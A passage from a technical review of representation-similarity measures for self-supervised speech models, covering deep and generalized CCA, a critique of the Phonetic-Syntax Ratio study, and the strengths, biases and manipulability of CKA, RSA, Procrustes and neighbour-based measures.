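They tested the method on recordings from the Wisconsin X-ray Microbeam Database, which tracked pellets attached to speakers' lips, tongue and jaw while they talked. One view had 273 acoustic features covering seven frames, and the other had 112 values for the pellets' positions over the same frames. In each of five experiments, they fitted the projections on 60% of the utterances, tuned the settings on 20% and evaluated the projections on the remaining 20%. The table averages the five results.

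| Method | Total held-out correlation in 50 dimensions | Average per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CCA | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| Kernel CCA, Gaussian | 28.0 | 0.56 |
| Kernel CCA, polynomial | 31.5 | 0.63 |
| Deep CCA | 36.6 | 0.73 |

Overfitting cannot explain the gains, because the scores come from new utterances. The relationship between tongue movements and the resulting sound is strongly nonlinear, and linear CCA finds less than half of the correlation that deep CCA does. But these inputs are hand-designed acoustic features and physical positions. A pretrained speech model has already passed the sound through many nonlinear layers, which may have made much of the sound's content linearly accessible, so deep CCA might not improve on linear CCA as much there.

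Deep CCA also has trivial solutions. For example, if the two networks are flexible enough and have one output each, both can learn to give $+1$ for one training example, $-1$ for another and 0 for all the rest. Their outputs then correlate perfectly, regardless of what the speech contains. Andrew and colleagues add small constants to the covariance matrices and penalize large weights. Karakasis and Saad note that the constants stabilize the covariance estimates but don't limit what functions the networks can learn.

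### More than two views

For three or more views there is no single correlation to maximize. Benton, Khayrallah and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis*, instead looked for one shared representation $G$ that every view can approximate. With $J$ views and $n$ examples, deep generalized CCA (DGCCA) solves

$$\min_{\theta_j,\, U_j,\, G} \; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big\lVert G - U_j^\top f_j(X_j; \theta_j) \big\rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad GG^\top = I_r$$

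Here $f_j$ is the network for view $j$, $U_j$ is a linear map applied to its output, and $G$ has $r$ numbers for each example. The constraint requires these $r$ numbers to be uncorrelated and to vary across examples, which rules out setting everything to zero. When the networks are fixed, $G$ and the linear maps have a closed-form solution. Let $P_j$ be the matrix that projects any list of $n$ values onto the lists that a linear map of view $j$'s outputs can produce. The rows of $G$ are then the top $r$ eigenvectors of $P_1 + \dots + P_J$, and the remaining error is $rJ$ minus the sum of their eigenvalues. Training alternates between solving for $G$ and adjusting the networks to reduce the error.

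With only two views and centred outputs, the top eigenvalues of $P_1 + P_2$ are $1 + \rho_i$, so the error is

$$2r - \sum_{i=1}^{r}(1 + \rho_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}(1 - \rho_i)$$

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the sum of the canonical correlations, as deep CCA does.

Benton and colleagues added phone labels to the X-ray recordings as a third view. They then classified each frame by the labels of its nearest neighbours, using only the projected acoustic features. The table gives the test accuracies.

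| Features | Views used in training | New speaker | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original acoustic features | – | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Deep CCA | sound, articulation | 46.1% | 65.8% |
| Linear generalized CCA | sound, articulation, labels | 50.2% | 69.8% |
| DGCCA | sound, articulation, labels | 54.2% | 72.3% |

Nonlinearity added 4.0 points for a new speaker and 2.5 for the same speaker. Deep CCA was less accurate than its input features, even though it succeeded at finding correlations. It had only 30 output dimensions and was trained without phone labels, and the information that sound shares with articulation evidently differs from the information that distinguishes phones.

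### The Phonetic-Syntax Ratio

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied DGCCA to pretrained speech models in *A Quantitative Approach to Understand Self-Supervised Models as Cross-lingual Feature Extractors*. They object that CCA, which Pasad and colleagues used in their studies, has limited freedom to model complex nonlinear relationships because network features often have many dimensions.

CCA can find spurious correlations when the data have many dimensions. A separate problem is that it can miss real relationships that are nonlinear. A nonlinear method can help detect these relationships, but its extra flexibility makes spurious correlations worse unless the analyst adds data, penalizes complexity or measures the correlations on held-out data.

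The practical question in the study was how well models trained only on English work for other languages. Li and colleagues compared HuBERT's features for each language with two references, the mel spectrum of the same recordings and the vectors that a BERT text model for that language produces from the transcripts. Each view passed through a linear layer, a sigmoid (a function that squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1) and a normalization step. They treated DGCCA's score for HuBERT and the mel spectrum as phonetic content, and its score for HuBERT and BERT as syntactic content. The Phonetic-Syntax Ratio (PSR) combines the two:

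$$\mathrm{PSR} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{phonetic score}_i}{\text{syntax score}_i} - 1\right)\cdot 100\%$$

If the scores were 0.46 and 0.40, for example, the PSR would be 0.15, or 15%. A positive value is supposed to mean that the features hold more phonetic than syntactic information.

For each language, Li and colleagues also trained one speech recogniser on HuBERT Base's frozen features and another on mel features. They expected phonetic knowledge to transfer from English better than syntactic knowledge, so they predicted that languages with a higher PSR would benefit more from HuBERT.

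| Language | PSR | Word error rate, mel features | Word error rate, HuBERT Base | Change in points | Training utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 11.5% | 13.1% | +1.6 | 138,878 |
| German | 0.15 | 10.0% | 11.3% | +1.3 | 196,464 |
| French | 0.16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | +0.7 | 254,863 |
| Russian | 0.23 | 7.9% | 7.8% | −0.1 | 13,189 |

### A perfect ranking of four languages

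HuBERT did better relative to mel features as PSR rose, exactly the order Li and colleagues predicted. But four languages have only 24 possible orders, so a meaningless score would produce this one 1 time in 24, or about 4%. German and French differ by 0.01 in PSR, and the paper gives no margin of error for the scores. If those two changed places, the rank correlation would drop from 1 to 0.8, and a random order gives a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

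Russian has the most extreme values in both columns, and it had less than a tenth as much training data as any other language. Li and colleagues attribute HuBERT's good performance in Russian to the small amount of data, an explanation that does not involve phonetic content. Without Russian, only three languages remain, and the probability of a perfect order by chance is 1 in 6.

The two columns might also agree for a less interesting reason. The PSR rises with HuBERT's similarity to mel features, and the error column compares HuBERT with mel features. If the two kinds of features hold much the same information about a language, recognisers using them should make similar numbers of errors. The absolute changes in error are 1.6, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives the same order. The data fit this explanation as well as the one about phonetic knowledge.

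Li and colleagues' abstract recommends the PSR for choosing between models. They trained recognisers on seven models but calculated the PSR only for HuBERT Base, citing limited computing resources. The study therefore does not show whether the PSR would have predicted the best model on average, wav2vec 2.0 Large. A test of the recommendation would hold the language fixed and vary the model.

### What the two scores contain

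A mel spectrum describes sound, including the speaker's voice, loudness and background noise, so similarity to it is a poor measure of phonetic content. In HuBERT, mel features are strongest in the early layers and phones in the last ones. BERT vectors encode meaning and word identity as well as syntax, and one of the paper's figures labels them "syntactic/semantic".

A higher ratio could also mean either that HuBERT's features resemble the sound more closely or that they resemble the text less closely, as one would expect when a model trained on English receives Russian. Li and colleagues report only the ratio, so we cannot tell which happened. Each language also has its own BERT, so a difference between two text models would change the PSR even if HuBERT handled both languages equally well.

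Several further problems are inferences from the paper's description of the method:

- **Fitting and scoring data.** The paper describes the scores as the loss of the converged network and names each language's test set as the input. It mentions no other data for fitting, so the scores seem to come from the same examples that the networks learned from. For linear CCA, Pasad uses cross-validation.
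- **Batch size.** Li and colleagues used batches of 32. After centring, 32 examples leave only 31 dimensions. If each network had 30 outputs, as in the speech experiment by Benton and colleagues, at least 29 of the 30 correlations in every batch would be exactly 1 for any data. With 10 outputs, the largest chance correlation would still be about 0.93. The paper does not give the number of outputs. Benton and colleagues used batches of 2,000, for which the largest chance correlation with 30 outputs is only about 0.24.
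- **Direction of the score.** The loss in the paper's equation falls as the views become more similar. If the scores are literally this loss, a positive PSR means that HuBERT is less similar to the mel spectrum than to the text. The software may instead return the total correlation with a minus sign, in which case the ratio works as intended.
- **Unit of speech.** The paper counts examples in utterances but does not explain how it turns a sequence of frames into one example. If it averages them, most of the phonetic detail in the mel spectrum disappears, and what remains mostly describes the speaker and the recording.

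The batch size could also explain why the PSR is near zero for English, since two scores close to their maximum would produce the same result. Li and colleagues consider the result reasonable because HuBERT should encode both the sounds and the syntax of the language it was trained on.

They applied DGCCA to the features as a whole rather than using it to locate information in particular layers. They drew their conclusions about layers from the weights that the recogniser had learned for mixing them, which were largest for layers 4, 11 and 12. Earlier comparisons with single-layer performance showed that such weights are an unreliable guide to what a layer contains.

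The paper, including its appendices, also doesn't report a linear CCA score on the same features. This is the most important omission, because the study used DGCCA on the grounds that linear CCA is inadequate. If linear CCA put the languages in the same order, the networks would have added nothing to the prediction. The check would have been quick, since linear CCA scores a layer in seconds, while DGCCA took about a day of GPU time per experiment.

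### How much a nonlinear estimate adds

Few later studies seem to have applied kernel or deep CCA to the layers of pretrained speech models. Neural estimates of mutual information are more common. They use a trained classifier to put a lower bound on how many bits a vector provides about a label. In *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective*, Liu, Yeh and Glass (2024) made the comparison that the PSR study lacks by using both a linear classifier and a three-layer network to estimate how much the last layer of several models reveals about each frame's phone. They trained the classifiers on LibriSpeech's development recordings and scored them on its test recordings.

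| Model | Linear classifier (bits) | Three-layer network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| HuBERT Base | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| WavLM Base | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| DinoSR (a later model of Base size) | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.81 | 3.87 |
| HuBERT Large | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| WavLM Large | 3.87 | 3.94 |

The network gains between 0.02 and 0.07 bits, less than 2% of the total, and the order of the models within each size stays the same. The gains for the Large models are bigger than the differences between some of those models, so the choice of classifier could matter in a close comparison. For phones in the last layer, a linear measure evidently captures nearly everything this network does. The experiment does not cover word timing or emotion, where nonlinear structure seems to matter more.

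Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, added background noise to speech and used a three-layer network to make the same kind of estimate for every layer of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 Base. Phone information peaked in layers 9–11, close to the peak found with CCA on clean speech, and fell throughout the networks as the noise increased. A plain spectrogram provided only 1.05 bits about the phone, compared with 3.47 from HuBERT's layer 11, which is another reason not to treat similarity to a spectrum as phonetic content.

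Han and colleagues then used the estimate to choose how a system for removing noise from speech mixes a speech model's layers. Such a system normally learns the mixture itself, and theirs put most of the weight on layer 0. When they instead fixed the mixture that carried the most phone information, a recogniser's word error rate on the cleaned speech fell from 6.6% to 6.1% with HuBERT and stayed at about 6.0% with WavLM. It rose from 6.3% to 6.5% with wav2vec 2.0, whose phone information has no distinct peak.

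Other studies still use linear CCA. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) uses PWCCA to compare WavLM's layers with 17 acoustic features, after reducing each layer to its 50 highest-variance directions. Like the truncation in SVCCA, this reduction limits chance correlations but leaves the measure linear. *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) also uses PWCCA, comparing one acoustic feature at a time with the layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model that assesses the speech of cancer patients.

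Clustering the vectors is an older and simpler way to estimate mutual information. Pasad and colleagues located phones in wav2vec 2.0 this way in 2021, so their evidence about phones was not entirely linear. *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation* (2026) uses it to judge how accurately a program has marked the boundaries between phones. In the product example, four clusters would separate the four combinations of features and recover the label completely. But clustering follows the directions of highest variance, so in the earlier two-feature layer it would mostly separate the speakers and miss the faint phone cue that linear CCA finds easily.

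## Comparing the geometry of representations instead

All forms of CCA fit projections to the data, and the more freedom those projections have, the more agreement can arise by chance. We can instead compare how the same examples lie relative to one another in two representations. If one layer places two recordings of "bat" close together and far from a recording of "moon", we can check whether another layer does the same. This requires little or no fitting, but unlike in CCA, the score depends on how much variance each direction has.

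### Centered kernel alignment

Let the rows of $X$ be the centred vectors of a layer for $n$ examples, and the rows of $Y$ those of another layer or a property. If dot products measure similarity, the Gram matrix is $XX^\top$, with large entries where two vectors are long and point the same way. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in the linear form that Kornblith and colleagues recommend, multiplies the matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adds them up:

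$$\sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top Y$, which are $n$ times the covariances between the features of $X$ and those of $Y$. Comparing all pairs of examples therefore gives the same result as comparing all pairs of features. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each view with itself puts the score between 0 and 1:

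$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert C_{xy}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert C_{xx}\rVert_F\,\lVert C_{yy}\rVert_F}$$

In the earlier two-feature layer, the speaker feature has a variance of 100, the phone cue has a variance of 1, and the cue has a covariance of 0.9 with the target. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.9^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\cdot 1} = \frac{0.81}{100.005} \approx 0.008$$

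CCA gives 0.9 on the same data because it ignores variance. CKA instead measures how closely the target's arrangement of the examples matches the layer's overall arrangement, which here depends almost entirely on the speaker. A low CKA score is therefore not evidence that a layer lacks phonetic information.

The difference is easiest to see along each view's principal directions. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be unit vectors listing the examples' positions along direction $i$ of $X$ and direction $j$ of $Y$, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances of these directions. If $p$ is the width of the smaller view, Kornblith and colleagues show that

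$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Both scores add up the same overlaps, but CKA weights each one by the variances of the two directions.

Phone labels make a high CKA score especially hard to reach. In a one-hot code, every phone is equally far from every other. CKA is 1 only if the layer gives all examples of a phone the same vector and spaces the phones equally. A layer that places "b" closer to "p" than to "s" scores lower, even if a linear classifier could separate all three perfectly.

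Rotating or reflecting a view, or multiplying all of it by one number, does not change linear CKA, but stretching a single direction does. Linear CKA takes little computation because its covariance form needs only three small matrices. For 180,000 frames, 768 features and 80 mel features, the largest is 768 by 768.

### Kernels, distances, rotations and neighbours

When a label is the product of two independent features, all the covariances are zero, so linear CKA is zero too. Kernel CKA can detect the relationship because it replaces the dot products with another measure of similarity. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the centred Gram matrices for the chosen kernels,

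$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L^2)}}$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the score in the product example depends on the bandwidth. It is 0.17 when the bandwidth equals the median distance between examples, 0.47 at half that distance, and approaches 0.58 as the kernel narrows. It does not reach 1 because the kernel also responds to each feature separately, and neither feature alone is related to the label.

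Kernel CKA has no weights to fit, unlike kernel CCA, but a very narrow kernel still makes it useless on real data. If every example resembles only itself, both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix, and any two layers score close to 1. For large samples, the Gram matrices in kernel CKA also take as much computation and memory as those in kernel CCA.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between examples in two views. The analyst computes the distance between every pair of examples in each view, lists the distances in the same order, and takes Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. For 7,000 phones, each list has about 24.5 million entries. Rotating, uniformly rescaling or shifting a view does not change the result if the distances are Euclidean, but rotation can change it if they are correlation distances, which are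 also common.

Using ranks allows the distances in one view to be a nonlinear function of those in the other, as long as both increase together. This does not help in the product example, where Euclidean RSA gives exactly 0. A pair of examples at the same corner of the square has matching labels, and so does a pair at opposite corners, but the first pair has the smallest distance and the second the largest, so their contributions cancel. Kang and colleagues cite a result that RSA with an added centring step is equivalent to CKA.

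Procrustes distance is what remains between two sets of vectors after the best rotation or reflection $Q$. If one view is narrower, the analyst can pad it with zeros. The solution has a closed form:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. If the analyst first scales each view so that its squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice this sum, which we can call the overlap. Computing the overlap takes one singular value decomposition of a matrix no larger than one layer's width by the other's.

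CKA adds up the squares of the same singular values, so it gives more weight to the largest ones. In the two-feature layer, Procrustes overlap falls between CKA and CCA:

| Variance of speaker feature | Variance of phone cue | CCA | Procrustes overlap | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.00008 |

When the cue shrinks tenfold, Procrustes overlap falls tenfold and CKA falls a hundredfold. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if CKA is close to 1, the Procrustes error is small at the best overall scale.

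Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the distances. For each example $i$, the analyst finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each view, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and computes the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Any change that preserves the neighbour lists, including many nonlinear distortions, also preserves the score. A direct search for neighbours compares every pair of examples. Phone labels don't give well-defined neighbour lists, because all examples of a phone are equally close, but one can count how many of an example's neighbours share its label. If a little noise is added to the features in the product example, each example's neighbours come from its own corner and all share its label. However, in a layer with dozens of high-variance speaker directions and one faint phone cue, neighbours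 would mostly come from the same speaker, so this measure could miss phone information that CCA finds.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Result on the product example | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, plain mean | any invertible linear map | 0 | none |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform rescaling | 0 | none |
| Gaussian CKA | the same, if the bandwidth follows the median distance | 0.17 to 0.58 | bandwidth |
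| RSA, Euclidean | rotation, uniform rescaling | 0 | type of distance |
| Procrustes overlap | rotation, uniform rescaling | 0 | none |
| Shared neighbours | anything that preserves the neighbour lists | 1, counting neighbours with the same label | number of neighbours |

Linear CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance reduce the problem of having many dimensions and few samples, but they do not solve that of nonlinear structure. Gaussian CKA and nearest-neighbour measures can respond to nonlinear structure, but they require choosing a setting that affects the result.

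### Chance scores and how to correct them

Kornblith's theorem about layers with more features than examples does not apply to linear CKA, because stretching a direction changes the score. But CKA still has an upward bias in small samples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for two unrelated random matrices with $p$ and $q$ features, which simplifies to

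$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n+1}}$$

For two layers with 1,024 features each and 600 examples, chance CKA is 0.63, where CCA would give 1. For 768 features each and 7,000 examples, it is 0.10. These figures assume independent features with equal variance. In a real layer, a few directions have most of the variance, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. The participation ratio, $\gamma = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, is a common estimate of this number. When $n$ is much larger than both layers' participation ratios, chance CKA is roughly $\sqrt{\gamma_x\gamma_y}/n$. In the two-feature layer with 7,000 examples, this is about 0.00014, so a score of 0.008 is tiny but far above chance.

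The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each example is compared with itself. These entries are positive in both views, so their products add to the score even if the views are unrelated. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for centring. With $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the resulting matrices and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it replaces each trace in the CKA formula with

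$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

The result is close to zero for unrelated views and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare image networks with brain activity recorded from people looking at the same images. Ordinary CKA rose through the networks' layers even when they shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the images. For magnetic recordings, shuffled and correctly ordered data scored the same. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered brain scans, but it showed no alignment for the magnetic recordings. A smooth CKA curve across layers can therefore come entirely from the data's dimensions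 and internal structure.

Debiasing does not correct for the unrecorded neurons that lower similarity scores in comparisons with brains. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that if one records $Q_x$ and $Q_y$ units from larger populations, the usual debiased score is too low by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_x-1}{Q_x}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_y-1}{Q_y}\right)}}$$

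If two perfectly aligned populations each have a participation ratio of 300, and 200 units are recorded from each, the expected score is only 0.40. The estimator also removes terms that pair a unit with itself.

For CKA, the shuffling method of Gröger and colleagues gives nearly the same results as the debiased formula. Chance CKA and Procrustes scores grow with the ratio of features to examples, whereas chance neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the layer's width. With ten neighbours and 7,000 examples, chance overlap is 0.0014.

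When Gröger and colleagues compared image and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Some of the trend in the first two measures remained, but most of it was evidently due to the size of the models. Gaussian CKA with a small bandwidth showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore conclude that models increasingly represent the same examples as neighbours, but not at the same distances.

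### Testing the measures on networks

To choose between measures, researchers need cases where they already know which representations should count as similar, so Kornblith and colleagues used the layer-matching test described earlier. In the image networks, linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45% for linear regression, 11% for PWCCA and 10% for SVCCA with a plain mean. Gaussian CKA did equally well with a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance, but its accuracy fell to 81% at 0.2 times. In the translation transformers, the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best measures, so CKA's large advantage in the image networks may not hold for speech transformers.

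Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argue that a measure should react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore the rest. They first compared pairs of BERT text models that differed only in their random starting weights. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish a change of starting weights from a move of three layers, and Procrustes could distinguish it from a move of four or five.

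They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detected once the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two models with different starting weights. They used a linear probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative to measure how much useful information was gone by then.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% originally) |
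|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA registered the change. This is the same problem as with the faint phone cue, but in a real network. The low-variance directions carried information about sentiment, and CKA gave them almost no weight.

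Ding and colleagues also measured how well each distance tracks differences in behaviour. In each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and ranked the others by their distance from it and by their difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

| What varies between the BERT representations | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
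| starting weights, layer | probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| starting weights, layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| starting weights, deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| fine-tuning run | accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| pretraining and fine-tuning runs | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| pretraining and fine-tuning runs | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

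CKA is best when the layer varies, and PWCCA is best when low-variance directions matter. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it is never far behind the best measure. Its average over the language tests is only slightly higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and a different choice of tests could reverse the order. None of the three predicts the last two behaviours well. The tests also compare one network representation with another, so they do not show which measure is best for comparing a layer with phone labels.

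### Changing the score without changing the network

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when one moves some of the examples together. Take a copy of a layer, leave a share $\rho$ of the examples in place, and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

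$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average vector of the examples that stayed in place, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length over all examples, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio. The shift creates one direction with enormous variance, which then dominates the score.

The result also applies to a single outlier. With 10,000 examples, a participation ratio of 50 and an outlier that started at average length, the limit is about 0.0007, even though the other 9,999 examples have not moved. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that large amounts of irrelevant noise can have a similar effect on otherwise identical representations.

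The plain mean of the canonical correlations barely changes under such a shift. Moving a group of examples in one direction changes the space of possible projections by at most one dimension, so in a 768-dimensional layer at least 767 of the correlations with the original stay at 1. This is useful if the shift is an accident, but if the shift is the most important difference between the layers, the mean will hardly show it.

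Davari and colleagues took the representations of images in the last hidden layer of a trained network and shifted those of one class without moving them across the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify more than 90% of the images correctly from either version.

They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while moving its layer-by-layer CKA scores towards chosen targets. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. A version whose layers all had high CKA with one another reached 85.5%, and one whose layers had low CKA reached 85.4%. They could also make the plot of CKA scores look like a carrot or a Christmas tree. Gaussian CKA was similarly easy to manipulate, though accuracy fell somewhat more in one case. In one of the retrained networks, a group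 of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest, as the theory suggests.

Ordinary training does not optimize for particular CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say that these changes may never arise in many applications. But high-variance outliers occur in trained networks. Before interpreting a sudden drop in a layer-wise CKA curve, an analyst should check whether the drop persists after removing the few examples with the longest vectors.

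### Similar behaviour, different geometry

If two networks produce different outputs, their representations must differ somewhere, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Klabunde and colleagues point out that even networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations.

Many models, including standard classifiers and language models that predict the next word, assign a vector $f(x)$ to the input and a vector $g(y)$ to each possible output, with the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. If two such models always give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns the $f(x)$ of one into that of the other. CCA between these vectors is then 1, but CKA need not be. *Contravariance Theory* constructs pairs in which a linear map predicts one representation perfectly from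 the other while their CKA approaches 0. For this final representation at least, the outputs determine the vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which is the same invariance that Kornblith and colleagues criticized in CCA.

Two models that assign nearly equal probabilities can still have representations that are not linearly related. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start with a classifier whose inputs form a cluster around each class vector. They create a second model by rearranging the class vectors and moving each cluster with its class. When the class vectors are long, both models assign a probability of almost 1 to the same class for every input, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is close to 0. But the clusters have different neighbours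 in the second model, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. CCA would correctly detect this difference even though the models' outputs are almost identical.

Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between image classifiers that performed similarly well. They also defined a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how the log-probabilities vary across inputs and possible outputs. They proved that if two models are close by this distance, their representations are nearly linearly related. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

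Model stitching is another way to compare networks. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that CKA can differ considerably from this functional measure and is harder to interpret. A CKA of 0.6 doesn't correspond to a fixed accuracy, whereas one can compare a stitched network's error rate directly with those of the original networks.

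## How the measures compare on the same speech models

Most of the tests described so far compared one network with another, but speech researchers more often compare a layer with labels. Pasad published the fullest comparison of measures for doing this. It covers the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, and three properties: phone identity, word identity, and word-sense attributes, which are used as a proxy for meaning.

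For every layer, Pasad computed linear CKA, Procrustes distance and ten versions of CCA. The CCA versions are PWCCA, SVCCA with four variance thresholds from 50% to 99%, and five averages of the ordinary canonical correlations. These averages use all the correlations, only the highest one, or just enough of the highest to make up 50%, 70% or 90% of the total. For phones and words, Pasad also computed the accuracy of a linear classifier and the discrete mutual information between layer and label. The scores come from about 8,000 phone segments, 7,000 word segments and, for word senses, 167,000 word segments.

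### Counting labels in clusters

To compute discrete mutual information, one sorts the pooled vectors into clusters with k-means and counts how many segments in each cluster have each label. If $n_{ij}$ of the $n$ segments are in cluster $i$ and have label $j$, and $n_i$ and $m_j$ are the totals for the cluster and the label, then

$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log_2\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,m_j}$$

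For example, a set of 100 segments might contain 50 "a" segments and 50 "s" segments. Cluster 1 has 40 of the "a" segments and 10 of the "s" segments, and cluster 2 has the rest. The uncertainty about a segment's label is 1 bit without knowing its cluster and 0.72 bits after learning it, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

Pasad divides the result by the entropy of the labels, which puts it between 0 and 1:

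$$\frac{I(C;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid C)}{H(Y)}$$

If every segment has its own cluster, knowing the cluster identifies the segment and therefore its label. $H(Y\mid C)$ is then 0 and the score is 1, even for a layer of pure noise.

The score is inflated well before that point. If 7,000 segments of 500 equally common words fell into clusters at random, the expected score would be about 0.57 with 500 clusters and 0.88 with 5,000, the smallest and largest numbers Pasad tried. For 8,000 segments of 39 phones, it would be about 0.06 with 78 clusters and 0.45 with 1,000. Pasad found the cluster centres on separate, much larger samples, but the bias remains because it comes from counting labels in clusters with few members. In Pasad's results, the number of clusters hardly affected the shape of the curves, but with more clusters they flattened towards 1 and became harder to read.

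### Why the highest correlation is uninformative

Nine of the ten CCA versions gave similar curves. The exception used only the highest correlation, which was high in every layer for both phones and words.

Pasad explains this by looking at what CCA can do with a one-hot label. If the label projection $b$ has a 1 for phone $k$ and zeros elsewhere, $b^\top y$ is 1 for every example of that phone and 0 for all others. CCA is free to choose this projection for any phone, so

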